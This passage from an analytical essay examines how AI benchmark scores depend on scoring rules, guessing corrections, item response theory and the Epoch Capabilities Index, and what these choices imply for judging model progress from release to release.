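Davinci-003's score fell from 60% to 20% once the true-belief controls counted. Such a habit could explain the drop, but so could scattered errors, most of which would fall on the controls because they supply 12 of the 16 answers. A model with a 90.4% chance of getting each answer right would get all four false-belief answers right in 67% of tasks and all 16 right in 20%. These figures are close to Davinci-003's, assuming that Kosinski's 60% covers both false-belief stories in each task.

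The drop alone therefore doesn't show that davinci-003 was especially bad at the controls. Ullman's altered stories are better evidence of a habit, since the model confidently attributed false beliefs to people who had none. Separate scores for each of Kosinski's eight stories would show how much the same habit affected his test.

### One set of answers, three scoring rules

*Humanity's First Exam* provides the figures that Kosinski's summary scores leave out. The top five models got 96% to 98% of its easy questions right on a single try, but their average was 86% when a group of four related questions counted only if all 16 answers were right. Kelly and colleagues published both scores for 18 models, along with the share of groups with at least one right answer out of 16.

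The researchers asked every question six times and calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from those six would all be right. That chance is 100% if all six answers are right, and one in three if five are. They then multiplied the results for the four questions in each group. One wrong answer out of 24 therefore lowers a group's score from 100% to about 33%.

The three scoring rules give very different pictures of the progress from one release to the next.

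| Older and newer release | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% to 100% | 96.8% to 97.8% | 83.4% to 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 100% to 100% | 85.7% to 93.4% | 49.7% to 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 100% to 100% | 83.8% to 87.1% | 44.7% to 56.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's gain over GPT-6 Astra is zero, 1 or 9 points on the same answers, depending on the scoring rule. Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would notice no difference, but someone who needs every attempt to be correct would notice a large one.

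The strict rule can also change the order of models. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try (96.1% against 95.6%) but slightly worse when all 16 answers had to be right (79.1% against 80.5%). Both differences are well within the margins of error.

The errors clustered, mostly across repeated attempts at the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its errors had been independent, its single-attempt accuracy would have given about 92%.

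Failing one question was a much weaker predictor of failing the other three in its group. If failures were independent, a model that answered 97.5% of questions correctly would get all four right in about 90% of groups, only slightly below the actual 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in all the top 12 models. They take it as evidence against a missing ability, since a model that lacked the ability should fail the whole group.

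But the failures weren't random. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and made few mistakes on the other three. Something about that question made it harder, even though the team had checked that all four had the same logic.

Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of requests, but the refusals were spread across several groups, and it lost 4.4 points under the strict rule. Nobody has given people the same test 16 times, so the 86% average has no direct human comparison, though it sounds poor for easy questions. People working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, even though the team had kept only questions that at least three out of four people answered correctly.

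### Floors, ceilings and item response theory

Even a test with one point per question can turn steady progress into a jump. Scores can't usefully distinguish models that are all guessing, or models that all get nearly everything right. Item response theory, the method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together, describes both limits with one curve. In the version with a guessing parameter, the probability of a right answer is

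P = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the respondent's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that difficulty, and g is the probability that a respondent with very little ability gets the question right.

Take a true-or-false test with g = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0, and five models whose abilities are equally far apart.

| Ability | Expected score | Gain over the previous model |
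|---|---|---|
| −4 | 51% | |
| −2 | 56% | 5 points |
| 0 | 75% | 19 points |
| +2 | 94% | 19 points |
| +4 | 99% | 5 points |

If a company released only the second and fourth of these models, the score would jump from 56% to 94%, much like the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on nested beliefs. A researcher who then tested the fifth might report that progress had stalled. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would be hard to tell apart, because the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points.

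Rearranging the formula gives (P − g)/(1 − g), which is the correction for guessing if g = 1/k. The advantage of item response theory is that a researcher can estimate g separately for each question. This value of g may be higher than 1/k if some options are obviously wrong, or lower if one wrong option is especially tempting.

A guessing parameter still can't remove response bias, because it is set for each question, while bias varies between models. LaMDA answered "true" to everything on MoToMQA, while GPT-3.5 leaned towards "false", so no single value of g for a true statement would suit both. The curve also assumes that better models are always more likely to be right. But on the trick questions that the small GPT-3 models got right by copying a number, scores fell before they rose, a drop that the curve could fit only as noise.

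Models can even score below chance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the four-option science test GPQA Diamond on several older open models. Three of them scored 13% to 15%, when guessing should give 25%, because they didn't put their answers in the required format. A later model could gain 10 points on this test by learning the format and then guessing.

### Many tests on one scale

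One way round floors and ceilings is to combine easy tests with hard ones, so that every model faces some tests of suitable difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

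so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. This resembles item response theory, but the data are average scores on whole tests instead of answers to single questions, which developers often don't publish.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test. For simplicity, suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 80% on the easy test, which puts it 1.39 units above that test's difficulty. Model Y scores 95% on the easy test, 2.94 units above its difficulty, and 20% on the hard test, 1.39 units below its difficulty. The hard test is therefore 4.33 units harder than the easy one. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 60%, or 0.41 units above its difficulty, so Z is 3.35 units ahead of X.

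The estimated gap between X and Z is especially sensitive to model Y's score on the easy test, because that score is near the ceiling. If Y had got 97% instead of 95%, Z would have moved another 0.53 units ahead of X. A change from 50% to 52% would have moved Z by only 0.08. The real index reduces this problem by connecting models through many scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

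### Does the index correct for guessing?

Epoch AI corrects for guessing before fitting the curve, since the formula itself has no guessing parameter. According to its *Included benchmarks*, it rescales scores on tests where guessing would earn points, so that random guessing counts as zero. For tests with a known rate of errors, it also rescales the top end so that the best possible score counts as 100%. Scores below chance become 0.1%, the lowest value the calculation allows, so the three models that failed to format their GPQA answers would be treated much like models that guessed.

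Rescaling corrects for chance but not for response bias or surface cues. On HellaSwag, one of the older tests in the index, LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% when Balepur and colleagues hid the text it was supposed to continue. With four options, rescaling turns 58.5% into 45%, while guessing would score zero. A model can therefore score well above zero on this scale while ignoring the question. Since a model may use the text when it has it, this doesn't mean that 45 points of an ordinary HellaSwag score are undeserved.

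The index also doesn't show whether GPT-4 gained theory of mind, because it includes none of the false-belief or faux pas tests. Ho and colleagues say their selection of tests probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

### The index's values and yearly rise

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The values below come from its data of 1 September 2026.

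| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113 | 105 to 118 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 124 to 131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159 to 165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

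The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among models without extended reasoning, it rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The September trend line predicted a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates all the values whenever it adds data.

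On this scale, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is 13 points and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is 24. The tests in earlier sections often suggest that the first gap is the larger one. On nested beliefs, GPT-4 scored 36 points higher than GPT-3.5 and had less than 12 points left to gain, so no later model could have improved by as much. A large gain on one test may mainly show that the test's difficulty lay between the two models' abilities.

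### How much a few releases can establish

Three releases can only suggest whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because many different curves pass through three points. The scores also depend on which version of each model a researcher chooses. Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 113 for its June 2023 version and 118 for its November version, and gives GPT-4 126 for March 2023 and 122 for June. GPT-4's lead therefore ranges from 4 to 13 points, although some of this variation is probably noise because the intervals are wide.

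A model's reasoning setting can affect its score as much as its version does. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of groups with extended reasoning switched off and in 44.7% when it reasoned at length. That 37-point difference is three times its successor's 12-point gain. When a newer model can reason at length and an older one can't, part of the gap between their scores comes from the setting.

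The effects of size and training are hard to separate even with better information than OpenAI provides. Ho and colleagues looked at how capability rose with training compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the training methods stayed the same. They used this to estimate how much of the rest of the field's progress came from better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the results from the three families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

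A change in the rate of progress is harder still to detect. Ho and colleagues searched their data for one and found that the rate had nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. But in simulated data with no change, the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's newer figures of 6 and 14 points a year are based on more data, with 10 models on one line and 13 on the other. The two lines make an acceleration more credible, but they don't prove that reasoning caused it, because developers were changing other things over the same period.

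### Straight line or exponential?

Recent progress looks linear on the index but exponential on another popular measure, the time horizon estimated by the organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a certain success rate. Epoch AI reports that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

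*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis really measures capability. To say that one jump is twice as large as another, a researcher needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of ability. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. But that follows from the shape of the curve it fits to the scores, and nobody has an independent measure of ability to check it against.

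The same problem arises in Kosinski's test, where the jump to GPT-4 was either equal to the previous jump or much larger, depending on whether one counted right answers or errors. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order.

Even the order depends on the test when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't place people both above and below the same model, so the essay uses four. Kelly and colleagues found a similar reversal on their easy questions, where people tended to do worse on the types of question that models did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types.
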